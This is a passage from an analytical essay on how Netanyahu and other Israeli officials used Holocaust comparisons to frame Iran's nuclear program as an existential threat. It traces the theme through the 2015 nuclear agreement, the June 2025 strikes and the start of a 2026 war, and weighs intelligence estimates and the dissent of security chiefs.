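Iran did not cross the line. Ahmadinejad left office in 2013, and his successor, Hassan Rouhani, offered to negotiate. Netanyahu responded at the UN that there was an "extraordinary" contradiction between Rouhani's words and Iran's actions, according to the United Nations summary. Netanyahu's Nazi comparison had begun with Ahmadinejad's threats, but he continued to use it after Ahmadinejad left office. The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Slams Iran at United Nation* reported that in 2014 he likened Iran, Hamas and the Islamic State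 movement to the Nazis.

### Two studies of the campaign

Leslie tried to measure the campaign by searching the archive of *The Jerusalem Post*, a conservative English-language newspaper, for articles from 1989 to 2015 that contained chosen words. He used software that shows each word in context to check that most of the references were valid. The monthly number of articles mentioning Iran rose from 43 before Ahmadinejad's election to 154 afterward, and it rose about fivefold in the opinion section. Before 2005, no year had more than 50 articles containing both "Iran" and "Holocaust". From 2005 to 2008 there were more than 200 a year, and nearly half of them also mentioned the nuclear program.

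Some of that increase did not come from analogies. A news report that Ahmadinejad had denied the Holocaust contains both words even if it never compares him to Hitler, and Leslie connects the first big jump, in 2006, to the denial. His counts are therefore better evidence of how often readers saw the two subjects together than of how often they were told that one resembled the other.

Leslie used transcripts from the Prime Minister's Office to count 127 separate public statements by Netanyahu on Iran from 2009 to 2015, and counted 17 by Olmert from 2006 to 2009. Allowing for the longer period, Netanyahu spoke about Iran roughly three times as often. His busiest years were 2013, when Rouhani opened talks and Netanyahu made 40 statements, and 2015, when the talks produced an agreement and he made 31. He made 11 in 2014. In 2012, when an Israeli attack seemed closest, he made fewer than half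 as many as in 2013.

In *Securitization climax*, Amir Lupovici places the high point in 2012. He notes that an issue often fades once it has been successfully securitized, but Israeli leaders used dramatic means to push this one to a new peak. His account is compatible with Leslie's count of statements, because Lupovici is interested in their intensity. One drawing of a bomb, for example, may have attracted more attention than a dozen interviews.

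Leslie thinks Netanyahu kept Iran at the top of the agenda partly to distract from the Palestinians and to present himself as the nation's protector. He also notes that in 2003, as finance minister, Netanyahu had recommended cutting the defense budget. Leslie is hostile to Netanyahu and describes his use of history as misuse throughout. But Netanyahu had been warning about Iran since the 1990s, including in years when, as he told the UN, it was not fashionable. He probably believed his warnings and also found them useful, as Begin had.

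The Israeli public seems to have accepted that Iran was a threat more readily than it supported an attack. In an April 2006 poll that Leslie cites, 78% of Israelis called Iran a real strategic danger, but only 37% favored an Israeli attack on its nuclear facilities, and 47% opposed one. By 2012 more than half saw a real possibility that an Iranian attack would harm them. Israelis were still arguing over whether to attack Iran after six years of comparisons with Hitler, and *The Israeli Public Debate on Preventing a Nuclear Iran*, from INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv, describes that year's public debate as unprecedented in scale. The public had known nothing of the 1981 and 2007 raids until they were over.

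### Could Israel deter a nuclear Iran?

Netanyahu had evidence for his fears. Iran armed and paid for Hezbollah and Hamas, both of which attacked Israeli civilians. In August 2012 Ahmadinejad called Israel a "cancerous tumor" to be removed. Netanyahu often quoted a 2001 speech by Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president and supposed moderate, who had said that one nuclear bomb would destroy everything in Israel, while the Islamic world would only suffer harm. Rafsanjani was right about the effect on Israel, because most Israelis live on a narrow coastal plain. Israel could not survive one mistake about Iran's program, so it had good reason to demand more certainty than other states did.

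The historian Benny Morris expressed the fear starkly in a January 2007 essay, imagining a second Holocaust carried out with missiles, in minutes, by people who would never have to see their victims. He thought Iran's leaders might risk their own country to achieve it. Morris was known for documenting the expulsion of Palestinians in 1948, which made it hard to dismiss him as a spokesman for the government.

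Lewis had first called mutual destruction an inducement in an article of August 2006. He argued that Ahmadinejad expected the return of a hidden holy man at the end of time, and noted that 22 August that year had a religious significance that might suit an apocalyptic attack. He did not say that Iran would attack that day, and no attack came. Morris predicted in July 2008 that Israel would almost surely bomb Iran within four to seven months, but it did not. Both men had overestimated a government's willingness to take a catastrophic step, though their errors do not show what Iran would do with a weapon.

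People who believed in deterrence replied that Iran's leaders had behaved as if they wanted to stay in power. In the 1980s they secretly bought weapons from Israel while publicly promising to destroy it. In 1988, after eight years of vowing to overthrow Saddam Hussein, they accepted a ceasefire with him because continuing the war might have brought down their state. Netanyahu told the UN in 2012 that deterrence had worked on the Soviets because they chose survival whenever it conflicted with their ideology. By that standard, the ceasefire suggests that Iran could be deterred too. But Netanyahu told *The Atlantic* that in the war Iran had "wasted over a million lives without batting an eyelash". Leslie, who visited the country, answers that memorials to the dead are everywhere.

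Israel could also retaliate. Foreign experts believe it has dozens of nuclear warheads and submarines that could fire them after a first strike. Arms Control Today's *The United States, Israel, and Iran* says a nuclear Iran would "probably not" put Israel's future in imminent danger, though it calls this answer "less than satisfying".

At AIPAC, Netanyahu listed several dangers that did not require suicidal Iranian leaders. Hezbollah might attack more freely under Iranian nuclear protection, Saudi Arabia and Turkey might seek bombs of their own, and Iran might threaten the world's oil supply. Israel and Iran, with short missile flight times and no direct communication, could also go to war by accident. These are his most plausible arguments, but except for the accidental war, they describe serious harm that Israel would survive. To call the threat existential, he needed a deliberate nuclear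 attack, which was the part of his case with the least evidence.

### Ministers and security chiefs who disagreed

Ehud Barak was Netanyahu's defense minister, as he had been Olmert's. In February 2009 he told army officers that Iran "may become an existential threat", according to Jewish Journal's *Barak* (2009). On 17 September, a week before Netanyahu took the Wannsee minutes to the UN, the newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* published an interview in which Barak said, "I am not among those who believe Iran is an existential issue for Israel." He explained that Israel was strong and that he could see nobody able to threaten its existence, according to the account of the interview in The Forward's *Barak*. He later told a parliamentary committee that Iran posed no existential threat "at this time" but could develop into one, according to Ynet's *Barak*. He probably believed throughout that Iran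 might endanger Israel's survival only if it acquired a bomb.

The Belfer Center's *Decision Time in Jerusalem* notes that Tzipi Livni, the former foreign minister, had questioned whether Iran was an existential threat before Barak did. It adds that such mild statements made news because the words "existential" and "Iran" had become almost synonymous in Israel.

In 2011, three current or former Mossad chiefs questioned Netanyahu's position on Iran. Meir Dagan, who had left the post in January, said publicly in May that attacking Iran's nuclear facilities would be a "stupid idea". Efraim Halevy, Dagan's predecessor, said in November that Iran was far from posing an existential threat. In December, Tamir Pardo, Dagan's successor, told a closed meeting of Israeli ambassadors that people used the term "existential threat" too freely and that even an Iranian bomb would not necessarily threaten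 Israel's existence. His remarks reached the press within days.

In April 2012 Yuval Diskin, who had headed the Shin Bet domestic security service until 2011, said he had no faith in Netanyahu or Barak. He accused them of basing decisions on messianic feelings and of misleading the public about what an attack could achieve. In August President Shimon Peres said Israel could not stop Iran's program alone. Netanyahu's aides answered that Peres had also been wrong in 1981, when he opposed the Osirak strike in a private letter to Begin.

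Olmert joined the critics in April 2013. He called the threat "exaggerated" and said Iran had not crossed Netanyahu's red line, according to Al Arabiya's *Iranian nuclear threat is 'exaggerated,' says Israel's Olmert* (2013). He recalled analysts telling his cabinet that Iran would have a nuclear capability by 2009 at the latest. In 2006 he had told audiences that it was too dangerous to wait. By 2013 he was out of office and at odds with Netanyahu, but he had also seen the analysts' 2009 deadline pass.

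Dagan is the most important of these dissenters for judging the influence of Holocaust memory. He had kept his grandfather's photograph on his office wall and spent years directing operations against Iran's program. His personal connection to the Holocaust was as strong as that of any of the politicians, and he was better informed than most of them, but he still thought an attack would be a mistake.

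Politicians disagreed openly as well. The day after Netanyahu read out the Auschwitz letters, Livni said that "Israel is not Auschwitz." Shaul Mofaz, who would defeat her in the Kadima party leadership contest three weeks later, said that Israel was not a ghetto. Mofaz had himself warned about Iran, predicting as defense minister in 2003 that it would have a bomb within a year. Zehava Gal-On, a left-wing party leader and the daughter of survivors, said that "not every enemy is Hitler and not every problem is Auschwitz," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Opposition blasts PM's Holocaust comparisons* (2012).

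This is some evidence against Lustick's claim that ambitious politicians cannot contradict the prevailing view of the Holocaust without harming their careers, since the three could at least reject a particular comparison. However, none of them said that Israel could ignore Iran, and none was in the government.

### Why Israel did not attack

According to a 2012 Israeli television report, Netanyahu and Barak told the security chiefs in 2010 to prepare the army for an attack at short notice. Dagan and Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, objected. Reportedly, Dagan thought the order could start a war without a proper cabinet decision, and Ashkenazi thought the preparations alone might start a war.

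Barak gave a fuller account in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015 against his wishes. He said he and Netanyahu had three times wanted to attack. In 2010 Ashkenazi would not confirm that the army could do it. In 2011 the army was ready, but two senior ministers, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, lost their enthusiasm, and without them there was no majority. In 2012 the chosen date fell during a joint exercise with American forces, and Barak did not want to drag the United States into a war.

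Leslie, relying on an article by Scott Lucas, instead says Barak was among those who warned Netanyahu that an attack would end as unsatisfactorily as the 2006 war in Lebanon. Barak may have changed his mind more than once, or told different people different things. In the recordings, he had a reason to present himself as resolute and his colleagues as timid. But in both versions, senior commanders resisted.

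Barak's list includes Steinitz, who in 2004 had described Iran as a regime "ready to sacrifice millions of people for its crazy ideology", as strong a claim of Iranian irrationality as any Netanyahu made. If Barak is right, Steinitz still balked when he had to decide on a strike. Barak himself had said publicly that Iran was not an existential threat but, by his own account, wanted to attack it anyway. If his account is accurate, neither man's public statements about the threat were a reliable guide to his position on a strike.

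Comparing the expected harms helps explain how people could accept the danger and still oppose an attack. An attack is worthwhile only if (p − q) × L exceeds C, where L is the harm of the catastrophe, p is its likelihood if Israel holds back, q is its likelihood after an attack, and C is the harm the attack itself would do. Netanyahu implied that L was enormous by calling the threat existential, and that p was higher by calling Iran's leaders apocalyptic. The commanders were mostly arguing about q and C. Israeli bombs might delay the program by only a year or two, because Iran's scientists would keep their knowledge, and Hezbollah could retaliate with tens of thousands of rockets.

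Diskin feared that an attack would make Iran rush to build a bomb. If he was right, an attack would make a catastrophe more likely, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against attacking. Comparisons with the Holocaust gave no evidence about the disputed question of how likely a catastrophe would be after an attack.

The other obstacle was the United States. According to a news report that Leslie cites, Israel had plans for an attack by 2012 but dropped them because Obama refused to support it. Israel could have attacked without American permission, as it had in 1981 and 2007. But Iran had built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and only the United States had bombs that might reach it. Israel would also have needed American help in a long war.

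Obama had made it easier to refuse Netanyahu by agreeing with much of what he said. Obama said that his policy was to prevent an Iranian bomb, not merely contain one, and that every option was available. Netanyahu quoted both statements with approval at AIPAC. Like Bush in 2007, Obama agreed that the threat was real but declined to take the action Israel wanted. His assurance also weakened the argument that Israel had to act at once, since the Americans would be able to attack Iran long after Israel no longer could.

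Netanyahu spoke publicly about appeasement and war, but his government was relying heavily on sabotage and economic pressure. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and the European Union greatly tightened their sanctions, and they then began cutting Iranian banks off from international payments. The United States and Israel had also reportedly used a computer virus to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, and unknown attackers were killing Iranian nuclear scientists. Leslie observes that Netanyahu never mentioned the virus in his speeches.

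Netanyahu may therefore have been bluffing, talking about annihilation to frighten other governments into imposing sanctions. If so, the campaign partly succeeded. The orders to the army and Barak's recordings suggest that, at least at times, he did intend to strike, although preparations would also have made a bluff more convincing. In May 2012 Netanyahu reportedly said in private that if an American attack could end the threat, Iranian retaliation against Israel would be "preferable to an atom bomb over our head". That sounds like conviction, but it also shows that he hoped the United States would carry out the attack.

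### The case against the 2015 agreement

By early 2015 the United States and five other powers were close to an agreement with Iran. On 3 March Netanyahu spoke against it in the US Congress. He began with Purim, the Jewish holiday that commemorates the defeat of a Persian official's plot to kill the Jews, and said that Iran's quest for nuclear weapons could threaten his country's survival. Near the end he turned to Elie Wiesel, a survivor of Auschwitz who was in the audience, and urged world leaders "not to repeat the mistakes of the past", as DW reported. He then declared that the days when Jews "remained passive in the face of genocidal enemies" were over, according to The Jewish Star's *The days when the Jewish people remained passive*.

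Between his opening and these closing words, Netanyahu argued on practical grounds that the agreement would leave Iran with a large nuclear program and lift the restrictions in about a decade. He said it therefore "paves Iran's path to the bomb", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu to Congress*. Many critics who never mentioned Hitler shared these objections. Netanyahu said the alternative was "a much better deal", not war, according to MPR News' *Netanyahu blasts 'a very bad deal' with Iran in speech to Congress* (2015). He told Congress to call Iran's bluff, arguing that Iran needed an agreement more than the Americans did.

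The practical argument and the historical one are hard to reconcile. Better terms at Munich would have made little difference because Hitler meant to break the agreement, so anyone who accepts that Iran is Germany in 1938 should reject every agreement with it. But someone who expects Iran to make concessions under economic pressure is treating it as a government that weighs costs. Netanyahu could reply that he wanted Iran to dismantle its plants, which would not require trusting anyone. That demand is coherent, but it still assumes that Iran would give in to pressure.

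Netanyahu was less flexible inside the cabinet. According to minutes that Leslie read, he said in February 2015 that an agreement would "enable Iran to arm itself with nuclear weapons". In January he had warned that Iran would remain a "threshold state", able to build a bomb quickly even if it was not building one. If the danger is Iran's knowledge, neither an agreement nor bombing can remove it. Leslie concludes that only a change of regime would have satisfied Netanyahu.

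Some Israeli and American writers added a religious reason to distrust negotiation. They said the Shiite doctrine of *taqiya* permits lying to enemies. The term refers to hiding one's faith to escape persecution. By the writers' wider reading, every Iranian concession was further evidence of deceit, and nothing Rouhani's negotiators said or signed could count in their favor.

The agreement of July 2015 required Iran to cut its stock of enriched uranium from about ten tonnes to 300 kilograms, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions. At Munich, Hitler gained territory and fortifications that left him stronger for war, whereas Iran, the suspected aggressor in 2015, gave up most of its enriched uranium in exchange for money and trade. Netanyahu's supporters made the serious argument that Iran would spend the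 money on Hezbollah and wait for the limits to expire. That dispute was about how long the agreement would hold and what harm it would do, and the comparison with Munich could not help resolve it.

Foreign governments already believed that an Iranian bomb would be dangerous, and had imposed sanctions for that reason at some cost to themselves. They regarded the agreement as the purpose of those sanctions. Obama complained that Netanyahu had offered no viable alternative, according to Gulf News' *Excerpts from Netanyahu's speech and rejoinder from Obama*.

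Israeli officials had also damaged their credibility by repeatedly predicting that Iran would soon have a bomb. Military intelligence said in 2003 that Iran was two years from a bomb, and in 2007 that in the worst case it could have one in less than two years. Also in 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons program four years earlier. After the Iraq war, Western leaders had reason to be wary of urgent warnings about weapons. Israelis could point out that the American agencies had been wrong about Iraq, and that Iran had continued to enrich uranium.

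The way Netanyahu delivered his message made it easier to reject. According to The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu Speech* (2015), the Republican speaker of the House invited him to address Congress, reportedly without consulting the White House, and more than 50 Democrats stayed away. The speech came two weeks before an Israeli election, which Netanyahu won. But in Washington he had turned a security question into a party dispute, and he needed Democratic votes to stop the nuclear agreement with Iran. That September, Senate Democrats blocked a resolution against the agreement.

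The Security Council unanimously endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in July 2015. Netanyahu returned to the UN on 1 October and said that seventy years after the murder of six million Jews, Iran was promising to destroy his country and the assembled governments had responded with silence (The Algemeiner, *Full Transcript*, 2015). He then stared silently at the delegates for about 45 seconds.

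## The June 2025 war on Iran

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in May 2018. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments, and by February 2021 it had abandoned them all. On 13 June 2025 Israel launched the attack it had held back from in 2012, killing senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists in the opening hours and bombing the enrichment plant at Natanz. On 21 June the United States joined the attack, striking Natanz, a nuclear complex at Isfahan, and the plant inside the mountain at Fordow, near Qom. A ceasefire ended the fighting on 24 June.

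Netanyahu announced the war in an English-language address, *Operation Rising Lion* (2025). He compared Israel's size to New Jersey's and said "long live America", so he was evidently speaking to Americans at least as much as to Israelis. He said that Iran's rulers had called for Israel's destruction for decades and now had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs. He said they had taken new steps in recent months to "weaponize" it, meaning to turn it into an explosive device, and unless stopped could have a weapon within a year, or within a few months. He said the Jewish state "refuses to be a victim of a nuclear Holocaust".

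Netanyahu's figure of nine bombs was a claim about Iran's capability. His remarks on weaponization were about intent, because that work has no use in a power station. He presented the threat as imminent by moving from saying that Iran "could" produce a weapon to saying, three sentences later, that this "is a clear and present danger to Israel's very survival". He passed over three things that would have to happen before Iran could destroy Israel. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would have to order a bomb, engineers would have to build one that worked, and someone would have to decide to use it.

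### Uranium for nine bombs

Netanyahu's claim about uranium was sound. On 31 May, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, up from 274.8 in February. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60%. No other country without nuclear weapons was making 60% uranium, and the agency called the buildup a "serious concern". Norman (2025), in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks*, reported that the stockpile was enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure, slightly more than Netanyahu had claimed.

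Iran would still have had to enrich the uranium further, convert it from gas to metal and build a device around it. The IAEA reported that Iran had produced no uranium metal since February, though equipment for making it was ready at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that having the material "should not be equated with a nuclear weapon", according to Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*.

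Inspectors had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had built since 2021, and they did not expect to be able to reconstruct the count. This helped Netanyahu's case, because a hidden plant was easier to imagine in 2025 than in 2012, when he drew his red line.

### What the scientists were doing

Netanyahu gave no evidence in the address for the new steps toward a weapon. Israel gave its fullest public account three months later in *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a paper it submitted to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The paper says that experts at SPND, a research organization under Iran's defense ministry, were working on neutron initiators, which trigger the chain reaction, and on systems for setting off explosives at many points at once. SPND had inherited staff from AMAD, the weapons program that Iran shut down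 in 2003.

Israel shared more intelligence with its allies than it published. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*, which relies on a source who knew the material, describes two allegations that were new to outside experts. The first was that Iranian scientists had hidden some nuclear material from inspectors. The second was that they were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force, apparently to prepare for fitting a warhead to a missile.

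American agencies had much of the same intelligence but drew a milder conclusion. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She added, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI* (2025), that a long-standing Iranian taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding, and that this probably emboldened those who wanted such weapons.

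The two countries' analysts were closer to each other than Netanyahu's position was to the evidence. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that both governments learned in the summer of 2024 that Iranian scientists were meeting to resume theoretical work on weapons. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, told them that there was never a "smoking gun" showing a breakthrough. A person whom Israeli officials had briefed said the Israelis still believed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. This person did not think Israeli intelligence had distorted its findings, but thought Netanyahu was "taking the inch and running a mile with it".

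Grossi told CNN on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. A second IAEA report of 31 May, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), had found that Iran still could not credibly explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. This finding was good evidence of deceit, but it could not support a claim about recent months because the agency traced the sites to a program that lasted until the early 2000s.

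People still disagreed about how much it mattered that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, thought it mattered little. He compared Iran to a football team that had gone 99 yards down the field and would surely try to score. The comparison assumes that Iran wanted to finish a bomb, but a government may prefer to stop just short and bargain with the threat of building one. Still, if Iran could finish a bomb within weeks, perhaps without outsiders noticing, the lack of an order was not much protection. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli official who had overseen arms control, told Shih and colleagues that the argument was "really hairsplitting", because the same work could mean either a decision to build a bomb or preparation for a possible decision.

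### "A year" or "a few months"

American estimates of how long Iran needed to build a nuclear weapon varied widely. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported that US intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* reported that the agencies had concluded before the war that Iran could probably make the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Both reports rest on anonymous sources. They could both be right, because a crude device takes much less time to build than a warhead that survives a flight on a missile.

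Netanyahu's timetable was therefore reasonable for a crude device, if counted from an order from Khamenei to build one. But he also said that Iran's missiles could "soon" carry a nuclear payload and kill millions. The estimate of up to three years applies to that threat. When a Fox News interviewer asked him about Gabbard's testimony, he replied that the intelligence had been "absolutely clear" about a secret plan to weaponize the uranium.

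### Preventive or preemptive

The Israeli army called the operation a preemptive strike, according to Israel National News, but against the nuclear program it was preventive, since nobody, including Netanyahu, said that Iran had a nuclear weapon or was about to use one. Netanyahu nearly conceded that the strike was preventive when he said that a leader's hardest decision is "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized". He used the generation that appeased the Nazis as his example, as Begin had in 1982.

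Netanyahu also quoted a rule of preemption, which he credited to the Bible, about rising first against someone who comes to kill you. The rule is in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law, in a passage about a burglar breaking into a house. The rabbis presumed that the burglar was ready to kill an owner who resisted him. Like Netanyahu, they were inferring intent, but they inferred it from a break-in already under way.

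In a legal paper of August 2025, reprinted in *JUSTICE* (2026), Israel's Foreign Ministry argued mainly that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict for years, so Israel needed no new justification to use force. Legal scholars writing in Just Security had also found this more convincing than a claim of anticipatory or preventive self-defense. Iran had, after all, fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. As a fallback, the ministry denied that the operation was "preventive self-defense" and said that it began when the threat was imminent. Under its main argument, Israel could lawfully have struck Iran without facing any threat to its survival, but the ministry still repeatedly called the threat existential.

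Israeli officials also used "imminent" unusually, to mean that Israel was about to lose its chance to act. The Economist noted that they used to count the months or years until Iran had a bomb. Once the war began, they spoke of a "point of no return", after which Israel could no longer stop Iran from rushing to build one. The foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called the operation the "last window of opportunity" in a letter to the Security Council, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa’ar, 2025). Begin had made the same argument about the fuel for Osirak.

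### What 7 October changed

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. Israelis routinely described it as the largest massacre of Jews since the Holocaust, and many compared the killers to the Nazis. *The Post-October 7 Specter of the Holocaust* (Wermenbol, 2025) collects examples. Three days after the attack Netanyahu told President Joe Biden that Israel had faced savagery not seen since the Holocaust. In January 2024 he held up an Arabic copy of *Mein Kampf* and said the duty of "never again" had fallen to Israel once more. Scholars objected in an open letter that such appeals misrepresent the causes of the violence.

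Israelis had long compared one another to Nazis. In 1995, opponents of the Oslo accords handed out a picture of their prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in an SS uniform. When Netanyahu spoke about Iran in 2012, he was asking people to imagine a massacre. By the time he said "Never again is now" on 13 June 2025, Israelis had lived through the massacre of 7 October 2023.

The attack also changed how Israelis judged worst-case arguments. Israeli intelligence had believed Hamas was deterred, so afterward an analyst could hardly tell ministers that an enemy's threats were only talk, or promise that his agency would see an attack coming. An unnamed Israeli official asked Shih and colleagues what would happen if Iran broke out toward a weapon and Israel could not detect it. "There is no safety zone left," the official said. The finding that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb was still valid, but it reassured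 Israelis less because they doubted they would learn of such an order in time. Ministers could therefore become more afraid of a catastrophe without any new evidence from Iran.

Israel said in its Geneva paper that documents its army captured in Gaza revealed a concrete Iranian plan to destroy Israel. This was some new evidence about Iran's aims, and it would make Tehran's speeches harder to dismiss as empty rhetoric. It would not show that Iran's leaders would accept nuclear retaliation. Nor does 7 October show this, since that was a failure to foresee a cross-border raid.

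Doubts about the reliability of intelligence can also favor diplomacy over bombing. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence's research department, thought Israel should have given diplomacy a chance. He pointed out that after the strikes Israel did not know where the enriched uranium or the centrifuges were, and that an agreement would have left fewer unknowns.

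### Why so few objected

From 2010 to 2012 the heads of the army and the Mossad resisted an attack on Iran, and Ehud Barak said that two senior ministers did too. In 2025 the cabinet appears to have been united. Netanyahu said in a victory speech that all the ministers had stood behind the decision, but the speech is weaker evidence than cabinet minutes would be, and any minister with doubts had good reason to keep them private that week.

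The Economist reported that the intelligence agencies backed the war, although they had clashed with Netanyahu and earlier prime ministers over Iran. Shih and colleagues found that most of the security establishment and most political parties supported it too. A minority objected to attacking while Trump was still negotiating and without proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Citrinowicz, the critic Shih and colleagues quote, was a former official with no power to delay an attack, unlike Gabi Ashkenazi, the army's chief of staff in 2010.

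Al Majalla's *Fact or fear* attributes the consensus to securitization, arguing that talk of national survival reduced a complicated question to a choice between war and destruction and pushed diplomacy aside. Fear probably made dissent riskier. But Netanyahu had used the same language in 2012 and did not get the strike he wanted, so the language cannot be the whole explanation.

Much of the earlier resistance to a strike had been practical, and by 2025 many of the practical objections no longer applied. Hezbollah's rockets had been a main reason to expect heavy losses. In the autumn of 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and Syria's government fell soon afterward. That October, Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025) notes that Israel's two exchanges of fire with Iran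 in 2024 had also given its pilots practice. A general who had opposed an attack in 2012 because of the expected losses could support one in 2025 without thinking any differently about Iran's intentions.

Secrecy also mattered because the plan depended on surprise. The Mossad had smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, and a public argument like the one in 2012 could have wrecked the operation.

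### The timing of the attack

On the first day of the war, Netanyahu told Israelis in Hebrew that he had ordered the destruction of the nuclear program in November 2024 and had first scheduled the attack for late April. "If Iran has nuclear weapons, we simply won't be here," he said, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu reveals*. By March, senior officials were saying privately that Israel would strike by June, with or without American participation, because Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. Shih and colleagues conclude that Israel attacked more because it had an opportunity than because of any new sign that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

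The dates do not prove that Netanyahu's alarm was a pretext, since the reports about the scientists went back to the summer of 2024. According to JNS, he also said during the war that the Iranians "began weaponizing with great vigor" after Nasrallah's death. If that is right, Israel's success against Hezbollah made Iran easier to attack but also gave Iran a stronger motive to want a bomb. An Israeli official insisted that opportunity alone would not have been enough. Still, an order given in November cannot have been a response to intelligence that arrived in the spring. The deadline came from Iran's air defenses, which would have been a reason to hurry whatever the scientists were doing.

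The order also came before the negotiations. Trump announced talks with Iran in April and asked Netanyahu to wait. The talks delayed the attack but did not change Netanyahu's mind, and Israel struck shortly before a sixth round. In his letter, Sa'ar called the war a "measure of last resort" and said diplomacy had proved ineffective. Israeli officials had a real worry that Trump would accept a deal that eventually let Iran build a bomb, but they had settled on force before they could know its terms. This is the best evidence from 2025 that the premise of an intolerable threat had narrowed the choices, though it concerns Netanyahu and his officials more than the public.

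American consent was harder to get. Trump warned Netanyahu in a tense call in May not to attack alone, according to Ynet, but Trump's advisers came to believe that nobody could stop Netanyahu. Menachem Merhavy, an Iran expert at the Hebrew University, told AFP he doubted Israel would have attacked if Washington had said no, Space War reported.

Israel also still needed American bombs for Fordow. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, infers that Netanyahu meant to draw the United States into the war. If so, it was a gamble. Brett McGurk, a former American diplomat, warned in the first days that an attack that left Fordow intact could make Iran more inclined to build a bomb.

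Trump joined the war, though his intelligence agencies had not changed their assessment. "I don't care what she said," he told reporters when they raised Gabbard's testimony. In 2007 George W. Bush had refused to bomb Syria's reactor because his agencies could not confirm a weapons program. Trump's acceptance of the threat mattered more than anyone else's for what the war could achieve, but talk of survival probably did not win him over. According to the NZ Herald, he had complained earlier in the year that Netanyahu was trying to drag him into a war. He then decided that Iran was stringing him along in the talks, and he moved toward joining only once the Israeli attack was under way.

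### Two threats removed

On 24 June Netanyahu told Israelis that the war had removed "two existential threats", one from nuclear weapons and one from 20,000 ballistic missiles. Without the war, he said in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* (2025), Israel "would have soon faced the danger of annihilation". On 13 June he had called the danger clear and present. The later wording places the danger in the future, which fits the intelligence better and describes a preventive war.

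The missiles were a late addition to the list of existential threats. Sa'ar had written in his letter that Iran planned to make 10,000 of them within three years, and Netanyahu now put the number at 20,000. By Israel's count, Iran fired more than 550 missiles and over 1,000 drones during the war and killed 31 people. At that rate, 20,000 missiles would kill about 1,100, close to the toll of 7 October. The true number would be far higher, because an arsenal that size would exhaust Israel's interceptors. Even so, conventional missiles could do appalling damage without destroying the state, and Netanyahu gave no estimate showing that they could destroy it.

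He also said that Israel had sent Iran's nuclear project "to oblivion" and killed the scientists who held the knowledge behind it. That same day, the press reported a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set the program back by perhaps a few months. Israel's atomic energy commission put the setback at many years, and the Pentagon soon settled on an estimate of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

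In his speech, Netanyahu declared the threat removed and promised to attack again if Iran tried to rebuild. The day before, Vice President JD Vance had acknowledged that Washington did not know whether the strikes had destroyed the highly enriched uranium. Netanyahu had opened his case for war with that uranium, and nobody outside Iran could say where it was when he declared the threat removed. By August the Foreign Ministry claimed less, writing in the paper reprinted in *JUSTICE* that Israel had stopped once it judged the imminent nuclear threat neutralized "for the time being".

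## The 2026 war and the threat declared removed, then revived

In June 2025 Netanyahu promised Israelis a victory that would "stand for generations". On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. In the months that followed, Netanyahu told the public first that Israel had to remove a threat to its existence, and then that it had done so. Two days before an election in October, he shared a warning that the danger was real and tangible.

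### Why there had to be a second war

In *Statement by Prime Minister Netanyahu*, issued in the first hours of the war, Netanyahu (2026) said that the operation would remove "the existential threat posed by the terrorist regime in Iran". The summer before, he had said that Israel had removed two existential threats, one from nuclear weapons and one from ballistic missiles. Bombs can destroy weapons and the factories that make them, but the threat he now described came from a government and might last as long as the government did. Eyal Zamir, the army's chief of staff, kept closer to the earlier focus on weapons. In remarks published by JNS, he said the army was dismantling Iranian capabilities that were "an ongoing existential threat", which is hard to reconcile with Netanyahu's claim eight months earlier that the threats had been removed.

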